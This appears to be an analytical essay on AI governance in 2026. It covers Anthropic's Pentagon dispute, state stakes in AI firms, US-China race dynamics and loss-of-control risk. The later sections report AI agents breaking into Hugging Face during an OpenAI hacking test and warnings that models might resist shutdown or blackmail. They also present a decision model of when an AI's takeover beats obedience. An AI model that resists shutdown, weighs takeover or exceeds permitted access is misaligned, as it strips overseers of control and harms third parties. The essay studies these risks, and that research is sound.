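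Amodei refused. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began to stop using Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic was formally designated, the official who had written the case for the designation emailed Amodei a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

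Hegseth argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that such decisions belong to the president and the people who elected him. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, so this is a serious objection to letting companies decide how a state may use AI. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see what the military asked the model to do, change it or switch it off. The department could also have bought from another company. Lin held that it was free to do so, but objected to the punishment that went beyond ending the contract.

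### Two laws, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic (2026) challenged each in a different court. The first, which Lin considered, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems when an adversary might sabotage them. It does not let him ban the supplier from other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with the supplier. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had denied the company a chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the law allows. The government's lawyers had already conceded in court that military contractors could go on using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

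The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. MeriTalk quotes its reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a contractor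 that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant it, because the full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the case is resolved, an AI company that displeases the Pentagon cannot know how much protection it has.

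The punishment hurt Anthropic less than its executives probably feared. Lin accepted that the measures threatened to cripple the company, but by May its revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year, about 47 times the level of early 2025, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In April, parts of the government had also begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software. A company with fewer private customers or a less useful model might have had to give in.

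### Who decides when a model is ready

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before release. Weeks earlier he had backed away from a reportedly stronger order. The one he signed rejects any licensing system, so a company may legally ignore it. The Cairo Review notes, however, that several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access and constant consultation, whatever the order says.

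Even without a licensing law, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 made for the public, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, and the government published no evidence. Nobody had settled in advance who could make such a decision, so officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies apparently worked it out as they went.

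A written standard, even a strict one, would help a developer in this position. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) reports that Anthropic has backed a draft bill that would have regulators block any model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He is appalled that the company would tolerate anything below those figures. A threshold also protects the owner of a harmless model from an official who merely dislikes the company. This is the closest a developer comes in the 2026 record to asking for an impartial rule on state power, since it would apply to every developer and under every president. But it would not restrain a government that already had the model.

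### Shares for the state

On the same day as the executive order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, equal to 50 per cent of their stock and payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with votes and board seats, and pay dividends to Americans. Three days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies, calling the idea "a partnership in this revolution".

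Sam Altman raised the idea of a government stake in AI companies with Trump in early 2025, according to reporting cited in Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). By July he was suggesting that each leading AI company give the state 5 per cent of its equity, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's own 5 per cent would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes the offer as a payment to a president who could otherwise attack the company, and quotes a news report that OpenAI wanted to defuse political pressure.

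Trump had already made such a bargain with Intel. In August 2025 he called on the chipmaker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government a tenth of the company. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted about 20 companies with federal stakes in June 2026 and 41 by around the start of December. Congress did not approve these investments. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. A week later he was reportedly considering one again. None of the stakes CBS News lists is in a developer of leading AI models.

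### The case for public ownership and the case against it

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until earlier in the year, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that had already begun. He told conservatives that a state-run AI could rewrite history, monitor everyone and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He partly blamed the chief executives of AI companies, whose predictions of mass unemployment had made voters receptive to nationalization, and joked that Sanders's bill would be a "stupidity tax" on them.

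Adam Thierer argues more generally in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competition shows which products and methods work, and that officials who owned part of the industry would have to pick them instead. He objects to minority stakes for the same reason as full ownership, and says that taxes and regulations that apply to everyone could address the same worries. An official at the Cato Institute adds that a government with shares in one company cannot regulate the industry impartially.

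In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want public ownership only if private ownership fails. They point out that a leading model is expensive to train and out of date within months, while Chinese companies give away models that are only slightly behind. If investors lose patience, Schneier and Sanders would turn the research into national laboratories under Congress and run the data centres like water or power utilities. Researchers' pay would fall towards civil service levels. Taking over a bankrupt company also avoids most of the fight over compensation, because its owners have little left to lose. In 2026 neither company was near bankruptcy, although OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for the year.

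Ackerman thinks that a few rich men hold a weapon of mass destruction and that the public must take it from them as a matter of sovereignty, without waiting for a bankruptcy or paying anything. He thinks the Defense Production Act could be used to do this. The Act as it stands is better suited to forcing a company to sell than to seizing it, and the Constitution requires compensation for seized property. But a chief executive has to consider what a future Congress might do, and Altman's 5 per cent is small compared with what Ackerman would take.

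Supporters and critics of government AI both worry about concentrated power, but they disagree about who would be more dangerous with it. Sacks imagines government AI under his opponents, while Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine it under a Congress that does its job. Bernie Sanders says his bill would let the government, which Trump led in 2026, block company decisions that harm Americans.

### Steering companies in China

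China's government could nationalize its leading AI developers much more easily than the American government could, and so has less need to. It can already influence them through security reviews, model registration, state purchasing, the allocation of computing power and quiet instructions from the party. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering".

The Chinese government also has a reason to leave the companies in private hands, since they depend on young engineers, quick decisions and open research. The best researchers might leave a company that answered to a ministry. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. The Cairo Review expects harsher measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if there were a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, the first steps would probably be tighter licensing, a larger party presence inside the company and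 compulsory access to its models.

A Chinese founder therefore has more reason to fear losing his freedom to decide than losing his shares. He also has less to gain than an American founder from asking for rules. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in one of two courts, while a Chinese company that refused the army would have to rely on the same authorities it had offended. It is safer for him to be useful and avoid looking like an obstacle.

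### How a threatened owner protects himself

Like any leader who may fall from power, an owner who may lose his company to the state has a selfish reason to support limits on whoever takes it over, including courts that can order them to compensate him. But he can instead put that effort into getting officials to leave him alone.

Suppose a shareholder in an AI company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Congress will take half of his shares. On average he will keep 85 per cent of them. If he gives the government 5 per cent now, he keeps 95 per cent, half of which Congress may still take. He breaks even if the gift lowers the chance of the tax to about 21 per cent, and if he dislikes risk he would accept a smaller reduction. The state would then get its money without a general rule.

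Another disadvantage for a company that fights for a rule against arbitrary takeover is that the rule protects every developer, including those that did nothing, while the company that confronts the government faces the consequences. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military with its models. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If all the developers had refused the same two uses, he would have had to negotiate or use the Defense Production Act on all of them.

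Some executives may also not feel the danger. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that the government would nationalize them, and that too many of them thought America would never do it. Karp sells software to the government and may enjoy raising the alarm. But if he described his peers correctly, they felt little uncertainty about keeping control even while Trump and Sanders were both talking about taking shares in companies.

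In the record up to December 2026, companies usually responded to pressure by accommodating it. They offered equity, accepted "voluntary" early access and took military contracts on the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic also filed in June to sell shares to the public, which would make confiscation more unpopular by spreading the loss over many investors, though they needed the capital anyway. An owner might instead rush to become too important to take over before the government acts. No public evidence shows a company rushing for this reason, but a company that did would be unlikely to announce it.

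Anthropic is the main exception, but it is weak evidence for the effect of uncertainty. Amodei defended his two limits by citing the model's failings and democratic values. He kept to them even though this made government action against his company more likely, and someone trying to protect his own position would probably have given in. The case does show that older general rules are valuable to someone who has fallen out of favour. Anthropic won before Judge Lin because the rights to criticize the government and to have a hearing already existed and belonged to everyone.

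### Officials who may lose the next election

An official who gains power over AI companies also faces uncertainty, because his opponents may inherit that power. In October, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations asked the appeals court in Washington to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that it would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that fell out of favour. Sacks used similar reasoning when he asked conservatives to imagine a government AI turned against them. But these people had already left office and gave up nothing by saying so. Sacks is also a technology investor and has his own reasons to keep the state out of the industry.

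Officials still in power have done little to bind their successors or themselves. The terms of the golden share in U.S. Steel give Trump personally its vetoes while he is president, then pass them to the Treasury and Commerce departments. So the drafters considered the years after Trump and left the power in place for the next president, who may be a Democrat.

This need not be careless. Suppose an official with two years left in office gains 1 unit a year from a power over AI companies while his party is in government, and his party has an even chance of winning the next four-year term. He gains 2 units for certain and an expected 2 from the next term. If the other side wins and uses the power against him, he loses some amount each year. The expected loss cancels the expected gain only if he loses 2 units a year, twice what he gains in a year when his party holds the power. If he cares less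 about later years, the loss would have to be larger still. A minister who expects an investigation or prison may well fear a loss that large, but one who expects a comfortable job in business probably will not.

The risk became more concrete when Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. A Cato analyst told CBS News that they would "definitely" look into the government's stakes in companies, and some Democrats had already asked for documents about three mining and minerals firms. From January 2027, people who agreed to those deals may have to explain them under oath to their opponents.

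Neither party knows who will win the presidency in 2028, so both have a reason to support limits that take effect in 2029. They could agree, for example, that the government may not buy a stake in an AI company without a vote in Congress, or blacklist one without a hearing. Limits that started at once would reduce Trump's own power for the remaining two years of his term, so he would have a reason to veto them, and Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each house.

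## Rival developers and rival states

A party that loses the presidency can win it back four years later. AI companies that fall behind have also caught up, often much faster. While that remains possible, no leader can count on staying first. Whether leaders have a selfish reason to support impartial rules between companies, and between the United States and China, depends on how long the lead will keep changing hands and on whether they expect it to.

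### How long a lead has lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI compares AI models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times by Epoch's count, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

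These figures count models, so they probably overstate how often one company lost the lead to another. Anthropic went about two years without the lead. Its Claude Fable 5 regained it in June 2026, scoring 161 to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported. By September OpenAI had the top score again, with 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

Losing the lead has also done developers little harm so far. Anthropic's revenue soared while it did not have the top model, and a company that expects to prosper in second place has little need for protection from the leader.

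The United States has stayed ahead of China. Epoch AI found that American companies had made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The leaders in June and September 2026 were also American. But rivals stay close. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The average gap since January 2026 was four months, up from the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. Epoch also found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier. A company that stopped improving would therefore soon lose its advantage.

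Based on this record alone, today's top model has little chance of still being first in a year, and its successor will probably come from one of a few American companies. Officials and commentators make bolder claims about the United States and China. In November 2026 the U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported, Chinese state media and commentators had claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, citing the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. Both sides have reasons to sound confident in public, but if they mean what they say, neither is very uncertain about its rank.

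### What could end the turnover

A leader could stop worrying about its rivals if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe what a state would need to gain one. AI would have to increase its military power very rapidly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it became decisive. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state cannot safely dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. A company needs much less to dominate another company, but both remain subject to a government.

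The jump could come from AI that does AI research. Better systems would speed up the research, which would produce still better systems. Suppose that research speeds up for any developer whose AI reaches a certain level, and that the follower reaches this level some months after the leader. The leader's head start then turns into a much larger lead:

| Head start | Lead if research goes 3 times as fast | Lead if it goes 10 times as fast |
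|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time a model stays first) | 5 months of progress at the old pace | 16 months |
| 4 months (closed over open-weight models) | 12 months | 40 months |
| 7 months (American over Chinese models) | 21 months | 70 months |

Once the follower also automates its research, the gap stops growing. It lasts only if the leader uses its advantage in the meantime, or if the follower cannot copy or steal what the leader has learned.

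The laboratories' measurements suggest that the automation of AI research has begun. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic's own models did the rating. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could do tasks taking a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still needed to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

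Faster research has not yet produced a clear jump in capability. The top score on Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate of 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. This is evidence against an explosive feedback loop so far, but one could still develop, because the loop might become strong only when AI can do nearly all of the research.

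Concentrated computing power could also keep the same developers in the lead. Whoever has the most chips can run the most AI researchers and experiments. On 16 November the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including those they rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that China was ordering few of them. If he is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, Chinese developers have done remarkably well to keep their models no more than about seven months behind. They may find this harder if research comes to depend more on chips and less on people. Export controls do not, however, widen the gaps between the leading American companies.

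A decisive advantage for one state therefore requires a large speed-up, a follower who cannot copy the results, and a way around nuclear weapons. Public evidence up to December 2026 supports only an early form of the speed-up, so continued turnover among companies is more likely in the near future than a sudden decisive lead, though no government can dismiss the possibility of such a lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

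Some Americans want a national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons not to run it. The case for racing rests on two assumptions: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and infer that a racing state would face war, loss of control of its AI, and upheaval at home.

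Some expect a US project to build superintelligence to lead to war, because China would see it as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid war if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but data centres and their power use are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

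The weak point is the step from feeling threatened to attacking a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might expect a limited strike to stay limited, and cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly started a military conflict. Players in a war game do not risk their own cities, so real leaders may be more cautious. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive also have less reason to attack.

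The argument about loss of control is stronger. A system that could defeat every army would endanger the state that built it if its operators lost control of it. The sudden jump that makes the system decisive would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, and they give an example in which a state would race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

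The few people who ran an advanced AI system could dominate their own country as easily as they could its enemies, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman treat this as a danger to the state, but individual people make the state's decisions, and a president who expected to control the system might not mind. The danger would deter only leaders who feared that somebody else in their own government or company would end up in charge.

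Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Even poor inspections might make each side that confident that the other is holding back.

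The result changes quickly if a government expects more from racing alone:

| Value of racing while the rival holds back | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| More than 10 | No amount is enough |

In the last case the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Which dilemma applies therefore depends on how much a leader thinks he would gain by winning. A leader who is confident that his engineers can control superintelligence, and that he will control the engineers, could value winning at more than 10.

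Inspection may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expected in 2024. They cite research arguing that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning its military secrets. They thought this would be easier with a superintelligence project because it would be separate from civilian AI. In 2026, however, the most capable systems are commercial products that companies also sell to governments, so an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden project from the next version of a popular product.

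A government that believes the winner of a race for advanced AI would also suffer has reason to hold back even if it is sure of finishing first. Uncertainty about who would win matters more to a government that thinks victory would be safe, because only the possibility of losing could persuade it to accept limits.

### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) noted that a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled and recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that would leave out export controls. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina also called a sweeping framework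 "unrealistic" and preferred narrow areas where both countries clearly share a risk, such as the risk that one side might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. In the American text, the next exchange was due "by November", and in the Chinese text "in November". Beijing called the talks the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was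 unclear which incidents the channel would cover.

In a November speech, Bessent said the US and China would keep competing but should share testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

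Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Chinese accounts say Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's version contained no specific limits on military systems. It adds that President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

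### Did uncertain rank move either government?

The agreed measures address accidents and misunderstandings, which threaten the leader as much as the follower. A government certain of winning would still want to know whether a strange cyberattack came from a runaway system or a hostile army. The two governments have announced no rules for how the winner must treat the loser, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposed promise would provide. Brookings (2026), which has run unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese experts for years, says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" sustained them. Mutual interest also seems to explain the official dialogue better than doubts about who will come out ahead.

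A government uncertain about its lead could seek fair terms or try to make the lead safer, and the United States mostly tried to make its lead safer. It tightened the chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that the understanding there would not affect the competition. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese commentators who said that fear had brought him to the talks may have been partly right, but they offered little evidence and had a patriotic reason to say so.

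Beijing appears uncertain, though mainly about who will govern the United States next. According to Minval Politika's summary of an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, Chinese experts expect hostility to return after Trump leaves office, if not before. The essay predicts that China will spend his last two years securing trade deals, investment and a lasting limit on American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to act quickly, but to secure terms that favour China rather than impartial rules.

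That last gain would harm Taiwan, which has not agreed to it. According to the essay, China is also likely to take a harder line with Japan and the Philippines. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also signed a general declaration on peace. The declaration did not mention the war in Ukraine or the conflict in Iran, according to Internazionale's *Equilibri autoritari* (2026). None of the three presidents expects to become Ukrainian or Taiwanese, so fair terms among them need not protect people in either place.

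## Losing control of the AI itself

Presidents can safely ignore positions they will never hold, but they cannot be as sure that AI systems will always obey the people who run them. A severe loss of control could ruin both the country that built the system and its rivals.

Coups, successions, government takeovers and rivals all move power from one person to another, but losing control of the AI could take power from everybody. A leader who fears this has another selfish motive for an agreement, because he and his rivals would share the loss. The fear does not put him behind a natural veil, though, because it does not make him uncertain about which position he will hold.

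### A contest that everyone can lose

In Forethought's contest for 10,000 units, the winner always keeps control of its AI. Suppose instead that the winner has a 25 per cent chance of losing control, in which case each side ends up with 1 unit. The United States still has a 95 per cent chance of finishing first. With base-10 logarithmic utility, its expected utility is 0.95 × 0.75 × 4 = 2.85, so its certainty equivalent is about 708 units. China's expected utility is 0.05 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.15, so its certainty equivalent is about 1.4 units.

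If a deal removed the risk, the two sides would have 10,000 units to share for certain. The surplus would be 10,000 − 708 − 1.4, or about 9,291 units, compared with 3,689 when there was no danger. But a deal that only divided the prize would leave each side with a 25 per cent chance of losing its share. The factor of 0.75 would then apply to both the deal and the race, and cancel out. The Americans would again insist on about 6,310 units, and the surplus would again be 3,689, counted in the units the parties would hold if they kept control.

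| Favourite's chance of finishing first | Surplus with no risk of losing control | Surplus if a deal removes a 25% risk | Surplus if the 25% risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 9,937 | 9,800 |
| 95% | 3,689 | 9,291 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 879 | 9,066 | 879 |
| 100% | none | 8,999 | none |

The bottom row shows the two motives separately. A country that is certain to win doesn't need insurance against losing to its rival, but it would still gain greatly from an agreement that kept its AI under control. Even people with linear utility, who are never swayed by uncertainty about rank, would gain about 2,499 units from such an agreement at odds of 95 to 5.

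However, this motive does not make the favourite prefer a fair division. If the Americans could write a rule fixing how much the winner keeps, they would choose 9,500 units with or without the danger. The danger would only make them more willing to accept less. If the two sides divided the surplus equally, it would reduce the American share from about 8,154 units to 5,353, because racing alone would be much less attractive to them. They would accept this only because they need China's help. If they could remove the risk by working more slowly on their own, without being overtaken, they would not have to give China anything in return.

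The weaker side may also care less about safety. In this example, the danger lowers the race's value to China only from 1.6 units to 1.4, because China expected to lose anyway. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety, because of moral hazard, the tendency to take risks when the harm would fall on others.

If losing control were much worse than defeat, the weaker side would worry more, but it might also accept worse terms. Suppose losing control would leave each side with a hundredth of a unit. China would then prefer a deal that gave it half a unit over racing, even though it would keep more than that after a defeat. A shared danger can therefore lead people to submit to one dominant power as easily as it can lead them to share.

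Uncertainty about staying in control works best as a motive for rules that reduce the risk of losing control of the AI. If every developer has to stop training a system that fails an agreed safety test, the leader and the follower both benefit, whichever of them built the system. Such a rule is impartial between them even when both know who is ahead, though it does not protect the loser of the race from the winner.

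### How the people in charge rate the danger

Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. That could include other disasters, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, so his figure for loss of control alone may be lower. If that risk were 10 per cent, a deal that removed it would still be worth about 7,368 units in the example, twice what it would be worth with no danger.

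Some of his staff are also worried. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend), agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

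Anthropic described the danger more formally in the prospectus for its initial public offering, which it published on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* notes that the company was describing future systems and did not claim that Claude behaves this way now. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

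Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so we can infer little about what Anthropic's executives believe from the length of the list. The prospectus may even understate their concern. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem.

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic (2026) sold them at $83 each, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 the next day, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. That price is no evidence that the danger is small because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would be worth the same if AI killed everyone, so a buyer has no financial reason to take that outcome into account.

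Executives who believe in the danger may still keep going, because a company that slows down is the only one to lose by it, while everyone shares the benefit. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has also reportedly committed to spending at least $518 billion on computing over the next decade, and it cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that.

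Anthropic has a commercial reason to care about its rivals' safety. It warned investors that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In a serious incident in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later delayed some of its training.

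OpenAI could still stop its agents, so this was not a full loss of control. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which makes the episode weak evidence about what AI would do in ordinary work.

The intrusion also harmed a company that had no part in the test. Controllers do not share the losses from incidents of this size equally, and a developer whose mistakes mostly hurt others has less reason to prevent them. Only a much larger failure would endanger the controllers themselves.

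### Reasons for thinking the risk small

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, argues that AI will remain subservient no matter how intelligent it becomes, because humans set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson argues instead that if humans and AI accept the same legal system, people can live on income from what they own. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, describes both views and disagrees with them. He cites experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers had not intended, which directly challenges LeCun's claim that humans set AI's goals.

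Tests of existing models have been fairly reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's summer 2025 models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. This is compatible with Amodei's 25 per cent, which concerns what more capable systems may do. Amodei allows in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that his concerns could turn out to be moot.

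Whether the danger leads to an agreement depends mostly on whether the side that is ahead believes in it. In the example, if the Americans put the risk at zero and the Chinese at 25 per cent, the Americans would still demand about 6,310 units, and the surplus would be no larger than if there were no danger. If only the Americans believed in the risk, the surplus would be about 9,291. After his September summit with Xi, President Trump rejected broader cooperation on AI. "When you're leading," he said, "you don't open it up to each other." He may think the risk is small, or may have been thinking only about who was ahead.

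### Treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated

People can still switch off today's AI systems, but if they lose control, they may one day depend on the goodwill of stronger ones. The statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, proposed that people should treat their inferiors as they hope their superiors will treat them. If neither humans nor AI systems know how long humans will remain stronger, both have a selfish reason to want a rule that forbids the stronger side to destroy or rob the weaker.

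The difficulty is getting an AI to follow Good's rule once it is more powerful than people. It would gain nothing by sparing them merely because they had once been kind to it. It might have learned to imitate human conduct during training, but then the training, not uncertainty, would protect people. An AI that expected to meet a still stronger AI would have a selfish reason to support the rule. One that was sure of remaining the most powerful would have no such reason, like the humans Hume described living among creatures too weak to resist them.

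Following the rule would also require humans to give something up now. Anthropic told investors that it had debated internally whether its models might have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. It listed questions about the models' consent and welfare among its business risks.

### Giving an AI something to lose

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts so that they can trade repeatedly with humans. An AI that owns nothing and expects people to switch it off has little to lose by fighting them. Expecting years of profitable trade would give it much more to lose, even if it did not care about humans.

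Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, measures this motive with a model in which an AI earns 1 unit of reward in every period it operates and values each period's reward 1 per cent less than the one before. Humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in any period. If the AI obeys forever, it can expect about 50 units in total. If it takes over, it earns about 99 units minus the cost of the takeover, so it gains unless that cost exceeds about 49 units. If humans could credibly promise never to shut it down, obedience would be worth 100 units, more than a takeover.

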